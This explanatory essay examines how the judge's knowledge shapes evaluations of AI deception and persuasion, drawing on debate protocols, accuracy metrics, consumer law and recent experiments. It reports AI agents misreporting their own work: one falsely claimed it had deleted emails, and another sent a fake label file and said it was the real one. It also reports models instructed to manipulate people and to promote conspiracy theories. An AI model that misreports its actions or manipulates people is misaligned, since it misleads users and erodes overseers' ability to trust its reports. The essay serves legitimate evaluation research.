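# Whose knowledge sets the bar in evaluations of AI deception and persuasion

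## Who judges, what they know, and how being misled is measured

Evaluations of AI deception and persuasion test whether an AI system can change what people believe or do, especially whether it can leave them believing something false. Developers run these tests before they release new models. Safety researchers run them to find out whether the people supervising an AI system would notice if it misreported its own work. In each test, the AI tries to mislead someone, and the result depends heavily on what that person already knows.

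Suppose an AI system summarises a clinical trial and writes that the drug cut deaths by a third. A lay reader accepts the claim. A cardiologist doubts it, because drugs of that class seldom reduce mortality so much, but can't rule it out. A colleague with the trial's results table open rejects it at once, because the drug cut the combined total of deaths and hospital admissions by a third, while deaths alone hardly changed. Whether the system can mislead people therefore depends on which people are meant.

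### Persuasion, deception and lying

Most researchers who study language models use "persuasion" as the broad term. In *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, Jones and Bergen (2024) define it as influencing someone through their own decision-making, in a way the person could in principle resist. It includes rational persuasion, which openly uses reasons and evidence, and manipulation, which covertly exploits weak points in how people decide. They treat deception as manipulation that induces false beliefs. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) uses much the same hierarchy. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) built on it in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, for the Google DeepMind experiments behind the manipulation results in the Gemini 3 model card.

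Persuasion succeeds if it changes the audience's beliefs or behaviour. The new belief may be true, and the system need not hold any view on the matter. For example, a chatbot can persuade a smoker to quit by citing accurate mortality figures.

Deception requires more of both the deceiver and the audience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition, which is intentionally causing someone to hold a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. If the audience sees through the attempt, no deception has taken place. A deceiver can also use only true statements, which philosophers call paltering. For example, "The drug cut deaths and hospital admissions by a third" is accurate, but a hurried reader can still think that a third fewer patients died.

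Whether a statement is a lie depends only on the speaker. A liar states something they believe to be false and intends the listener to believe it. The statement is still a lie if the listener doesn't believe it or if it turns out to be true. In a Sartre story that the encyclopedia cites, a prisoner invents a hiding place for a comrade who, unknown to the prisoner, really is hiding there. The traditional definition also requires the speaker to take the listener for a person, so nobody can lie to a robot. But anything that can hold beliefs can be deceived. If an AI system has beliefs, another AI system that convinces it of a falsehood may therefore have deceived it without lying to it.

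Both definitions depend on what the speaker believes and intends, and scholars disagree over whether language models believe or intend anything. Jones and Bergen avoid this problem by not requiring intention. They say a system deceives whenever it induces false beliefs, and they reserve *strategic* deception for cases where the falsehoods depend on rewards or instructions, so that the same system can give true answers when the incentives favour them. This broader definition also counts ordinary errors as deception. If the system in the drug example had seen only a press release that already contained the mistake, the lay reader would have been just as misled, but the system would not have lied.

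### Target, judge and labeller

Studies often merge three roles. The target is the person or model whose belief or behaviour the system tries to change. The judge decides whether to accept what the system says. For scoring, the labeller decides what was true and whether the system was misleading.

Merging the roles of target and judge sometimes does no harm. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave people a ten-question quiz with two possible answers to each question, while a human or a language model argued in a chat window for one of them, sometimes the wrong one. Each quiz taker filled both roles, but an answer key determined which answers were correct.

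When an AI system works out of the user's sight, the user can know much less about what it did than the judge who decides whether its report is deceptive. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents everyday chores in simulated email, shopping and music applications, where users often see only the agent's report. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its quota of queries, deleted no emails and reported that it had deleted every eligible thread. Another language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, judged each run by reading the full record and voting three times. It found deception in 24.8% of the Gemini 3.1 Pro runs on which it reached a verdict, and in none of those by Claude Opus 5. These rates measure how often the agents' reports were misleading. No human users took part, so the study doesn't show how many people would have believed the reports.

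A labeller can also be ignorant. In another of these chores, the agent had to forward a return label, but the file was unreadable. One agent told the user so. Another created a text file with the original filename, emailed it, and reported that it had sent the printable label. It scored higher on task completion than the honest agent.

Automated persuasion tests also blur the roles, but less visibly. Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) ran nine of them side by side in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*. In one, the target supplies the score. It is a simulated person that fills in a questionnaire about its intention to eat less meat, once after the first round of the conversation and again after the last. In another, a separate model rates the persuasion attempt from 1 to 5. A third has no target, and a model compares a written argument with a reference text by GPT-4.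 All of these scores are called persuasiveness.

Akbulut and colleagues distinguish propensity from efficacy. Propensity is how often a system uses manipulative tactics, which a labeller can count from transcripts. Efficacy is how much the targets' beliefs or behaviour changed. In their experiments, propensity did not reliably predict efficacy, so a labeller's count cannot replace measuring the effect on targets.

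### Five parts of a judge's knowledge

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, group the domain knowledge, tools and other resources a person uses to check a claim into a single "information state". Considering these resources separately helps when comparing experiments, because two judges can be equally easy to fool for different reasons.

A lay reader who lacks a cardiologist's knowledge of the subject may have no belief about it or a false one, and "non-expert" covers both cases. A false answer is easier to believe when it fits a misconception the reader already holds. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose ten scientific and technological developments that few members of the public know well, and balanced their judges so that about half began with the correct general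 belief and half with a false one.

Access to the material behind an answer is separate from expertise, because even a cardiologist can't know what is in a table they haven't read. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, isolated access by asking questions about science-fiction stories that the judge could not read. General knowledge was almost no help with an invented plot, and in 91% of the debates the judge's opening estimate was within five percentage points of even odds.

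Judges also differ in whether they know that the other party is an AI and that it may mislead. Liu and colleagues told quiz takers that their partner might be a human or an AI and that its input "may or may not be helpful". Akbulut and colleagues gave their model a covert goal and debriefed participants at the end. Judges also learn during the task that the system may mislead. After quiz takers stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for the wrong one, compliance with Claude fell from 72.6% to 60.5%.

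Time and tools can matter as much as expertise. Michael and colleagues took their hard questions from a reading test. For a question to qualify, most readers given 45 seconds with the story had to get it wrong, and every reader without a time limit had to get it right. Liu and colleagues banned web search and AI tools, with exclusion as the penalty. The ban makes the experiment better controlled, but it also leaves judges less able to check claims than people with a phone would be.

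The remaining part is what the system itself believes. A judge who knew that the system believed its own statement was false could distrust the statement without knowing any medicine. A system's beliefs are hard to find out, so experimenters mostly use a record of what it had seen instead. In the AgentDecept runs, a command's result counts as known to the agent only from the next turn, so a report isn't counted as concealing a fact that arrived after it.

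Four designs are common, and they fill in these parts differently. The entries give the usual arrangement, from which individual studies depart.

| Who judges | Subject | Material behind the answer | That it is an AI and may mislead | Time and tools | The system's own beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people (naive raters) | Little | None, or excerpts | Varies, often vague | Minutes, often without web search | Unknown |
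| Subject experts | Trained | Varies from the answer alone to the full file | Usually known | More time, sometimes reference works | Unknown |
| Informed overseers | Enough to follow the record | Everything the system saw | Known | Ample | Known in the strict version, inferred from the record in practice |
| Language models as judges or simulated targets | Broad but uneven | Whatever the prompt contains | Whatever the prompt states | Seconds, with tools only if the experimenter adds them | Unknown, unless researchers can read the system's internal states |

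### Debate and consultancy

Two procedures come up constantly because they put a poorly informed judge in front of a better-informed system and record what happens. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the first, debate, in which two AI systems argue in short statements and a human decides which gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so each system has a reason to expose the other's falsehoods. The idea works if lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. Michael and colleagues ran a version with human as well as AI debaters. Both debaters had read the story and could show the judge short verbatim quotations. After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer, then either stopped or accepted a small points penalty to continue.

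Michael and colleagues compare debate with a baseline called consultancy, in which the judge questions a single expert. The expert argues for an answer picked at random, and so defends the wrong one half the time. They meant this as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common method of training a model on people's ratings of its output. In that worst case, raters cannot tell true from false and end up rewarding whatever sounds true. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) drops the random assignment, arguing that forcing the consultant to defend falsehoods handicaps consultancy in the comparison. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) adds a "double consultancy", in which the judge reads a case for each answer but neither advocate sees the other's. Comparing double consultancy with debate measures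 what refutation contributes.

### How to measure being misled

The simplest measure is the false acceptance rate, the share of a system's false answers that the judge accepts as true:

false acceptance rate = false answers accepted ÷ false answers shown

On its own this figure includes errors that the judge would have made anyway. Subtracting those leaves the system's contribution:

rise = false acceptance rate − error rate without the system

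The quiz experiment has the control group needed to separate Claude's effect from people's own mistakes. People working alone got 70.2% of the questions right, compared with 55.1% when Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for the wrong answer. Each question had two options, so choosing wrongly meant accepting the false answer. The false acceptance rate was therefore about 30% without Claude and 45% with it, an increase of about 15 points.

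*An Assessment of Model-on-Model Deception* (Heitkoetter, Gerovitch and Newhouse, 2024) defines "deception rate" differently, as the share of the questions a judge first gets right that it then gets wrong after reading a misleading explanation. This is usually larger than the rise in wrong answers. Suppose 70 of 100 judges start out right. If 20 of them switch to the wrong answer and 5 of the other 30 switch to the right one, the share of wrong answers rises by 15 points, but the deception rate is 29%. Two studies of equally misleading systems could therefore report different numbers because they used different measures.

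None of these measures has a place for true answers when the system argues only for falsehoods. The omission is serious, since a judge who rejects everything has a false acceptance rate of zero and is useless. Balanced accuracy repairs it:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of false answers rejected + share of true answers accepted)

Blanket rejection now scores 50%, and so does blanket acceptance. Heitkoetter and colleagues scored their models this way for exactly that reason.

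Even a diligent judge faces a trade-off between accepting false claims and rejecting true ones. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc analyse a person who tests an AI system's claim through a series of small checks, rejects it at the first failure and accepts it after enough passes. Each further check makes a false claim less likely to survive, but also gives the person another chance to reject a true claim by mistake. Their bounds allow a rough calculation. If we assume that a check done properly catches a false claim half the time, that the person does it properly 95% of the time, and that the AI system always supplies what the check needs, then a false claim passes one check with probability at most 1 − 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.525.

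If the person requires five passes, a false claim has at most a 0.525⁵, or 4%, chance of acceptance, and a true claim has at least a 0.95⁵, or 77%, chance. If the person requires ten passes, these bounds fall to 0.2% and 60%. Taking both bounds at face value, the extra checks lower balanced accuracy from 87% to 80%, because the person rejects many more true claims and only slightly more false ones.

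Some work earns a grade instead of a verdict. For such cases *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) defines an evaluation error:

Δ(π) = J_obs(π) − J(π)

J(π) is the average score that behaviour π would get from an ideal evaluator who sees everything the agent did, and J_obs(π) is its average score from an evaluator who sees only part of it. A worse behaviour can look best only if its evaluation error, J_obs(π) − J(π), exceeds the better behaviour's error by at least the difference in their true scores. An evaluator who overrates every behaviour by ten points therefore still picks the best one. Errors cause a wrong choice only when they are uneven, as when one behaviour's flaws are harder to see than another's.

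Many contested questions, in public policy for instance, have no answer key. Akbulut and colleagues asked 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India to mark a belief on a scale from 0 to 100, then to talk with the model for at least five exchanges or, in the control group, to read static information cards, and then to mark the scale again. A natural summary is:

effect = average shift towards the favoured side after the conversation − average shift after the cards

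The cards were also one-sided, so this difference measures how much persuasion a conversation adds beyond that of slanted text. The scale cannot show whether anyone was deceived, because it does not measure whether they ended up believing something false.

Scales are also useful when there is an answer key, because they separate a wavering judge from a thoroughly misled one. Michael and colleagues scored judges by the base-2 logarithm of the probability they assigned to the correct answer, minus a penalty for extra rounds. Before the penalty, a judge who gives the correct answer a 50% probability scores −1. A judge who gives the wrong answer 51% scores about −1.03, and one who gives it 90% scores about −3.3. Counting only how many judges accepted the wrong answer would not distinguish the last two.

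### An invented example

The figures in this example are invented. System A answers 200 questions about clinical trial reports, 100 correctly and 100 falsely, and adds a paragraph of explanation to each answer. System B gives the same answers with different explanations. System A's explanations are warm and confident but imprecise about the medicine, while System B's are dry and medically sound except for the figure they misreport. Four judges see all the answers and explanations: a naive rater, a physician who has not read the reports, an overseer who can consult them, and a language model given only the question, answer and explanation. The second column gives each judge's error rate on the 100 false answers when no explanation is attached.

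| Judge | False answers accepted, no explanation | A: false / true accepted | A: balanced accuracy | B: false / true accepted | B: balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive rater | 35 | 60 / 80 | 60% | 44 / 74 | 65% |
| Physician | 15 | 24 / 86 | 81% | 39 / 85 | 73% |
| Informed overseer | 3 | 3 / 97 | 97% | 3 / 96 | 96.5% |
| Language model | 22 | 41 / 90 | 74.5% | 28 / 71 | 71.5% |

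A misleads the naive rater more, with a rise of 25 points against 9 for B, but B misleads the physician more, with a rise of 24 points against 9 for A. The physician notices A's imprecise medical claims and finds nothing wrong with B's, while the naive rater responds to A's confidence and finds B hard to follow. Balanced accuracy shows the same reversal, so a general reluctance to believe one of the systems does not explain it. The overseer catches nearly everything, so the overseer's results cannot show which system is more misleading.

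With the language model as judge, the result depends on the measure. Its false acceptances make A look worse, as the naive rater's do. Its balanced accuracy makes B look worse, because it also rejects 29 of B's true answers, but that three-point difference is well within the noise for a test of this size. The gaps for the naive rater and the physician, 16 and 15 points, are each about 2.3 standard errors if the items are independent, which is only suggestive. A hospital that took those gaps at face value and chose on the lay ratings would buy B, the system more likely to mislead its physicians.

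## The case for testing on ordinary people

A hospital choosing between two systems can list the people who will read the answers, but the developer of a general-purpose chatbot can't. Some of its users are physicians, but most have no training in the subject they ask about. Many also ask alone, so an expert's ability to spot a misleading answer doesn't protect them. Researchers who test on ordinary people argue that the judges should be people like these users, because the users suffer the consequences of a false belief or bad decision, and how likely they are to end up with one depends on what they already know.

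Akbulut and colleagues argue for testing on ordinary people because an attempt at manipulation succeeds only if it changes someone's view. They add that users' expertise and biases vary from field to field, so developers should test a model in the fields and countries where people will use it. Medicine is the usual example. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues point out in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (2025) that models can give patients convincing but incorrect advice about cancer treatment, and that the public often lacks the knowledge to check it.

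Some of the harm does not depend on the audience. Akbulut and colleagues also hold that trying to manipulate someone harms them even when the attempt fails, because the manipulator tries to bypass their reasoning instead of engaging it. A labeller can find that harm in a transcript without considering how gullible the listener was. The argument for ordinary judges concerns the harm done when manipulation succeeds.

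### Whose reaction the law counts

Advertising regulators faced the same problem long before chatbots, and they have disagreed about how gullible a consumer the law should protect. American courts once protected nearly everyone. *Unfair Trade Practices and the Federal Trade Commission*, a textbook chapter, quotes an appeals court as saying that the public the law was meant for included "the ignorant, the unthinking, and the credulous". An advertisement could then break the law merely by having a capacity to deceive.

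The Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 1983), the US consumer-protection agency, narrowed this in a policy statement sent to Congress. It would now act against claims likely to mislead a consumer "acting reasonably in the circumstances" about something that mattered to their choice. Its example of an unreasonable consumer is someone who believes all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. Two commissioners dissented, and critics complained that the change would make deception harder to prove. The agency nevertheless adopted the standard in a 1984 case, *Cliffdale Associates*, as the Justice Department later recounted in a brief.

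The reasonable consumer differs from the average consumer. Under a note to the statement, a claim counts as deceptive if it misleads a significant minority of reasonable people, even if most read it correctly. An experiment that reports only an average shift could miss that minority. Such an experiment would also count the Danish pastry mistake, which the FTC ignores.

The standard also changes with the audience. When a seller targets children, the elderly or the terminally ill, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would react, noting that dying patients may be especially susceptible to exaggerated claims of a cure. When a drug company advertises to doctors, the agency assumes a doctor's knowledge. The FTC also considers whether people could find information missing from an ad elsewhere and how familiar the public is with the product.

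European consumer law has a similar structure. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 protects the average consumer, who is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. But if a practice is likely to distort the behaviour only of an identifiable, especially vulnerable group, and the trader could have foreseen this, the average member of that group sets the standard. The directive lists age, infirmity and credulity as sources of vulnerability. Credulous consumers, whom the Americans had largely stopped protecting, therefore still have some protection in Europe as a group.

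Article 5 of the EU's AI Act adds a ban on AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban can apply whether distorting behaviour is the objective or the effect, according to wording quoted in Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. In the law firm DLA Piper's summary (2025), the technique must also appreciably impair a person's ability to make an informed decision, cause a decision the person would not otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

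Researchers can use a control group to test whether people made decisions they "would not otherwise have made." Impaired ability to decide is harder to measure, because people also change their decisions when given good information.

The AI Act's ban on manipulation has applied since 2 February 2025. On 4 February, the European Commission adopted guidelines on it, which Radel-Cormann, of the European Audiovisual Observatory, describes as non-binding. The Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* cover manipulation in the same chapter as the separate ban on exploiting people's vulnerabilities. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, one aim of the two bans is to protect the people most susceptible to manipulation. The guidelines count people with disabilities among the vulnerable. EPR, a European network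 of disability services, reports that the guidelines interpret "significant harm" as including physical, psychological, financial and economic harm. No ethics committee would let researchers inflict significant harm on volunteers, so Akbulut and colleagues measure small changes in belief and small sums of money as signs of the risk.

Two further documents apply to developers before they release a model. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists harmful manipulation among four systemic risks that makers of the most capable models commit to assess and mitigate. Its definition covers distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers, particularly over several turns of conversation and where people can't reasonably detect the influence. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, the company's policy for dangerous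 capabilities, has included a threshold for manipulation since September 2025. A model reaches that threshold if it could systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, and this could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm.

Neither document specifies how much the recipients know. A sample of the public suits the code's concern with large populations, but it poorly represents the high-stakes decision-makers the code also covers, such as a minister or a bank's head of risk. Together, the code and the FTC's rule about doctors strongly support testing on whoever receives the message, which means ordinary people for a consumer chatbot and supervisors for a technical report addressed to them.

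### How far ordinary people move

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments run at Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The experts that commentators say AI beat were doing the persuading. The 6,923 targets were online survey participants, whom the researchers had not selected for knowledge of the subject.

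In the main experiments, each target rated one of ten positions on UK policy from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a human or an AI that argued for the position, and rated it again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with a model about something non-political. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, prepared for about eight paid hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

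| Who did the persuading | Rise in targets' agreement beyond the control group (points) |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters, after coaching on the AI that beat them | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The AI's lead seems to come from volume. It replied in under a second with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' length and pace, its checkable factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters. Across the human and AI conditions, the number of such claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect.

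The AI's lead over human persuaders was smaller among targets who knew more about the issue (5.4 points) than among those who knew less (7.0 points). Because this lead is relative to human persuaders, it doesn't show how much knowledge protects someone against the AI itself. Knowing more than other survey participants also doesn't make someone an expert.

When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 of the targets again five to ten months later, the AI's effect among them had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a statistically undetectable 0.4.

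Akbulut and colleagues varied the subject and the country, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues varied the persuader. Their nine experiments covered public policy, finance and health. For finance, participants believed they were trying out an AI investment platform and divided a hypothetical sum, $1,000 in the American version, between a steady fund and a risky one. For health, they chose between two supplements, one stronger but with more side effects. The policy questions were real, but the researchers had invented the funds and supplements, so nobody could know about them beforehand. In these trials, participants knew they were talking to an AI but not which option it was promoting.

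The researchers gave Gemini 3 Pro a covert goal. In one condition they also told it to use specific manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or false urgency, and in the other they told it not to deceive or invent misinformation. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of its replies contained a manipulative tactic in the first condition and 8.8% in the second. In both conditions the model swayed people more than one-sided information cards did, but on policy the researchers found no significant difference between the two conditions. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less change in belief, and maligning opponents was correlated with more. These correlations are exploratory, because the researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons.

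The model was most effective in finance and least effective in health. On health topics, people who talked to the version without tactics were less likely to strengthen an existing preference than people who read the cards. This may be partly because the health cards, which looked like reviews from a focus group, were unusually persuasive and left the model less room to improve on them. Participants also found the model more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health, possibly because of its built-in caution about medical topics.

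Results from India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, while results from Britain and the United States differed significantly from each other in 5 of 14. Anyone who reports that a model has passed a test on "ordinary people" therefore has to say where those people live and what the conversation was about.

### Is a changed attitude a false belief?

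None of these results shows that anybody ended up believing something false. Simon (2026) notes in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that people often conflate persuasion with manipulation. A voter who hears good arguments for a policy and moves 13 points towards it may have learned something. In the fourth experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, donors could give away part of a £1 bonus. They gave Save the Children an average of 14.7 pence more after talking to the AI than after talking to professional canvassers. They may also have learned something, and giving more was not an error.

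Accurate information alone can produce such shifts. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment in which 95.7% of the chatbot's claims passed a threshold for accuracy, and concludes that inaccurate claims were not the main source of the chatbot's persuasive effect. A developer's model could score high on a persuasion test while making almost no false claims.

Defenders of ordinary judges can reply that such people would have changed their minds just as readily for bad reasons. Hackenburg and colleagues checked the persuaders' claims and found that the share that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with the target's sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. This is suggestive, but the researchers did not assign anyone to hear falsehoods, so persuaders who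 made more inaccurate claims may have differed in other ways.

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) assigned some people to hear a case for something that was probably false. Each of 3,996 American adults named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. A language model then argued for or against the theory. The researchers also fact-checked the theories with a web-connected model, which rated 91% of them false.

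In the first experiment, the researchers used a version of GPT-4o whose safeguards they had removed. Participants' belief in the theory averaged about 55 at the start. It rose 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell 12.1 when the model argued against it. The difference in size was not statistically significant, so the truth had no advantage on average. The ordinary version of GPT-4o gave nearly the same results. Participants also rated the model that promoted the theory as more informative and more collaborative than the one that criticised it.

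Models that made more false claims were not reliably more persuasive. In a later experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23.2 points while 40.7% of its claims were false. Gemini 3 Pro raised it by 16.1 points with 88.6% false. GPT-5.2 mostly did not follow the instruction and argued against the theories, so belief fell by 14 points.

Costello and colleagues also told GPT-4o to promote the theories using only accurate arguments. The share of clearly false claims dropped from 22.8% to 5.9%, and the rise in belief from 11.9 points to 4.6. In about 15% of those conversations the model never tried to promote the theory, and often ended up arguing against it. In the rest it still raised belief by paltering, selecting suggestive facts and leaving out context. If true statements can lead people towards a false theory, a claim-by-claim accuracy score of 95.7% doesn't establish that nobody was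 misled. Researchers also need to know whether the conclusion was true.

There are reasons not to read these results as mass conversion. Belief rose from 55 to 69, which is still far short of conviction. Shifts of 40 points or more were more common when the model told the truth (16% of participants) than when it didn't (7%). Willingness to post about the theories also followed a different pattern from belief. Conversations against a theory made people much less inclined to post in its favour, while conversations promoting one made them only slightly more inclined to, if at all. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they privately find plausible.

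The sample also limits the results. Costello and colleagues chose people who were unsure because comparing committed believers with committed sceptics would have mixed the model's effect with existing differences between the groups. That was sensible for comparing the two directions of persuasion, but it means the results describe people with no settled view to defend. The researchers name sceptics and firm believers as subjects for later work.

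Danry and colleagues knew from the start which of their test statements were true. Their 589 participants each rated 20 statements, either trivia or news headlines, from "definitely false" to "definitely true". They then received feedback from an AI system and could revise their ratings. Some participants saw only a verdict of true or false, while others saw an explanation. The feedback was honest for some statements and deceptive for others. Deceptive explanations changed beliefs more than honest ones did. They also raised belief in false headlines and lowered belief in true ones more than deceptive verdicts alone did.

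People had some defence even without knowing the subject. Danry and colleagues found that explanations were less credible when their reasons didn't support their conclusion. Readers can notice that an argument doesn't follow without knowing whether its premises are true, but this doesn't help them detect a false premise in a valid argument.

The objection therefore holds against citing a shift in opinion on immigration or taxation as a false acceptance rate. But ordinary people can serve as judges of true and false answers as well as anyone can, provided the experimenter knows which answers are true. In experiments set up this way, deception has worked.

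### What people assume about the chatbot

These experiments differ in what participants thought they were talking to, which affects how far people are persuaded. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed their partner was an AI, and others believed it was another participant. In both cases, a language model wrote the replies and was instructed to argue against the person's initial view. People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and moved further towards its position.

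Tomaino, a marketing researcher at the University of Florida who ran the studies with Jung, thinks the reason is that people see little point in arguing with a machine. In pilot studies, they rated AI as less persuadable than a human, and many described its position as hard-coded. Arguing back strengthens a person's own view by making them think of reasons for it, so someone who only listens is easier to persuade. Further experiments fit this account. When Tomaino told participants that the AI could change its mind, they argued more and its advantage shrank. Giving them the goal of persuading it had the same effect. The advantage also disappeared when the message was one-way, because participants could not argue back with either a human or an AI.

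An experimenter who disguises a model as a human may therefore underestimate its effect on people who know they are using a chatbot. A test that has people read a single argument leaves out this mechanism.

Awareness of the AI's purpose works in the other direction. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* found that telling people about a chatbot's persuasive intent reduced its effect. A notice that says only "you are talking to an AI" does not disclose that intent. Akbulut and colleagues kept the AI's goal covert, so they measured how people respond when nobody warns them about it. Users of a chatbot with a hidden commercial or political aim would be in that position, unlike users of an openly partisan one.

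People also differ in how readily they trust. Costello and colleagues pooled their four experiments and used a machine-learning method to look for traits that predicted how movable someone was, measured as the gap between the model's effects in the two directions. The gap was about 17.5 points in the least movable quarter of participants and 39.1 in the most movable. People who trusted AI more moved further, and frequent users of AI moved less. More educated people were slightly more resistant, while age and political identity were not reliably associated with movability. The resistance of frequent users doesn't show that AI-literacy training would work, because they may differ from other people in ways that training would not reproduce. Danry and colleagues found that neither cognitive reflection (the habit of checking one's first intuition) nor a person's level of trust in AI necessarily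 protected them against deceptive explanations.

Such variation is a problem for anyone who relies on averages, as the FTC's concern for a significant minority suggests. In *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*, the organisation FAR.AI argues that a model that fails to persuade the people in a study might still influence vulnerable audiences whom the study left out, and that on criminal topics even a low success rate could do serious damage. FAR.AI therefore measures whether a model attempts to persuade at all, with another model playing the target. This avoids experimenting on vulnerable people, but it doesn't show how many of them would have been persuaded.

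### Outside the experiment

A more practical objection is that the experiments make persuasion unrealistically easy. Participants have signed up to pay attention, often for money, and they hear only one side. Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, thinks it is harder to get people's attention than to persuade them. In ordinary life, a campaigner has to compete for that attention.

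Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for effects of AI persuasion in the American midterm elections of November 2026 and found none. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans accounted for about 90% of the spending but lost badly, and polls in key races had underestimated the Democrats by about four points. Some campaigns also used chatbots to canvass voters by text message, and one reported that only 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied. OpenAI's first report on earlier covert influence operations that used ChatGPT covered five, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such operations spread.

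The election result is weak evidence by itself. Most of that money bought advertisements, whereas the experiments tested conversations, and a party can lose for other reasons even if its advertisements help a little. The reply rate is more informative because it directly measures the bottleneck, which is the share of targeted voters who engage. Suppose that every voter who replied had a full conversation and moved by 13 points, as in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. The average shift across all the voters targeted would be 0.017 × 13, or about 0.2 points. If the effect then faded to 1.9 points, as it did among the people surveyed again months later, the average would be about 0.03 points, so a large effect per conversation can still have no visible effect on an election.

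Low cost may make up for some of the limits that attention places on AI persuasion. Simon cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that, including the cost of reaching people, persuading one voter costs between $48 and $75 with a language model and $100 by traditional campaigning. If that is right, AI persuasion is competitive despite those limits.

Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, written for the research organisation Forethought, compares two tests of GPT-4o on arguments from a Reddit forum where people post opinions and invite others to change them. In OpenAI's test, contractors' ratings put the model's written arguments at about the 78th percentile of human contributors. In a field test, researchers in Zurich covertly ran AI accounts on the forum itself, and the accounts reached the 98th percentile. The accounts lied about who they were, and one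 posed as a trauma counsellor. The study drew heavy criticism as unethical, but Linch considers it more realistic because of the lying, since anyone using AI to deceive the public would lie too. Its targets were unpaid and free to look things up, but they had asked for counter-arguments, so the study provides little evidence about people who would rather not listen.

Linch still gives more weight to the lack of visible effects in the world, and places current systems somewhere between the median person and the median professional at persuasion. This estimate doesn't contradict the experimental results, because it covers much more than conversation, including mass movements and long relationships.

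Much of this dispute concerns campaigns that must interrupt people. Tadepalli limits the argument to political and social media persuasion, and leaves aside, for instance, an AI that controls what a platform recommends. But defenders of ordinary judges worry most about people who open the chatbot themselves. Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots each week, sometimes about politics. A patient who asks a chatbot whether to stop taking a drug is already giving it the attention that a canvasser has to win. For that patient, the paid conversation in an experiment is a fair approximation of real use, and may even understate the exposure, because the patient may come back every day.

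The lack of rival sources is a more serious defect. In the policy experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, participants could not leave the browser window, which stopped them from discovering that the civic organisations in the study were fictitious. Costello and colleagues did provide a correction. After the model had promoted a conspiracy theory, they told participants that it had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, belief then fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. People outside a study seldom receive a correction so prompt or so closely matched to what they heard. Even so, users who consult a sceptical friend, a second chatbot or a search engine are better protected than participants who had no other source. Users who rely on a single assistant lack that extra protection.

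None of this makes the participants much more like the people who supervise AI systems. An engineer who reviews an AI agent's report on its own work is responsible for checking it, knows something about the task and often has a log of what the agent did. The experiments gave their participants no such responsibility, knowledge or log. Someone who cites a 13-point shift on tax policy as evidence that the engineer would accept a false report assumes that the log and the knowledge of the task make no difference.

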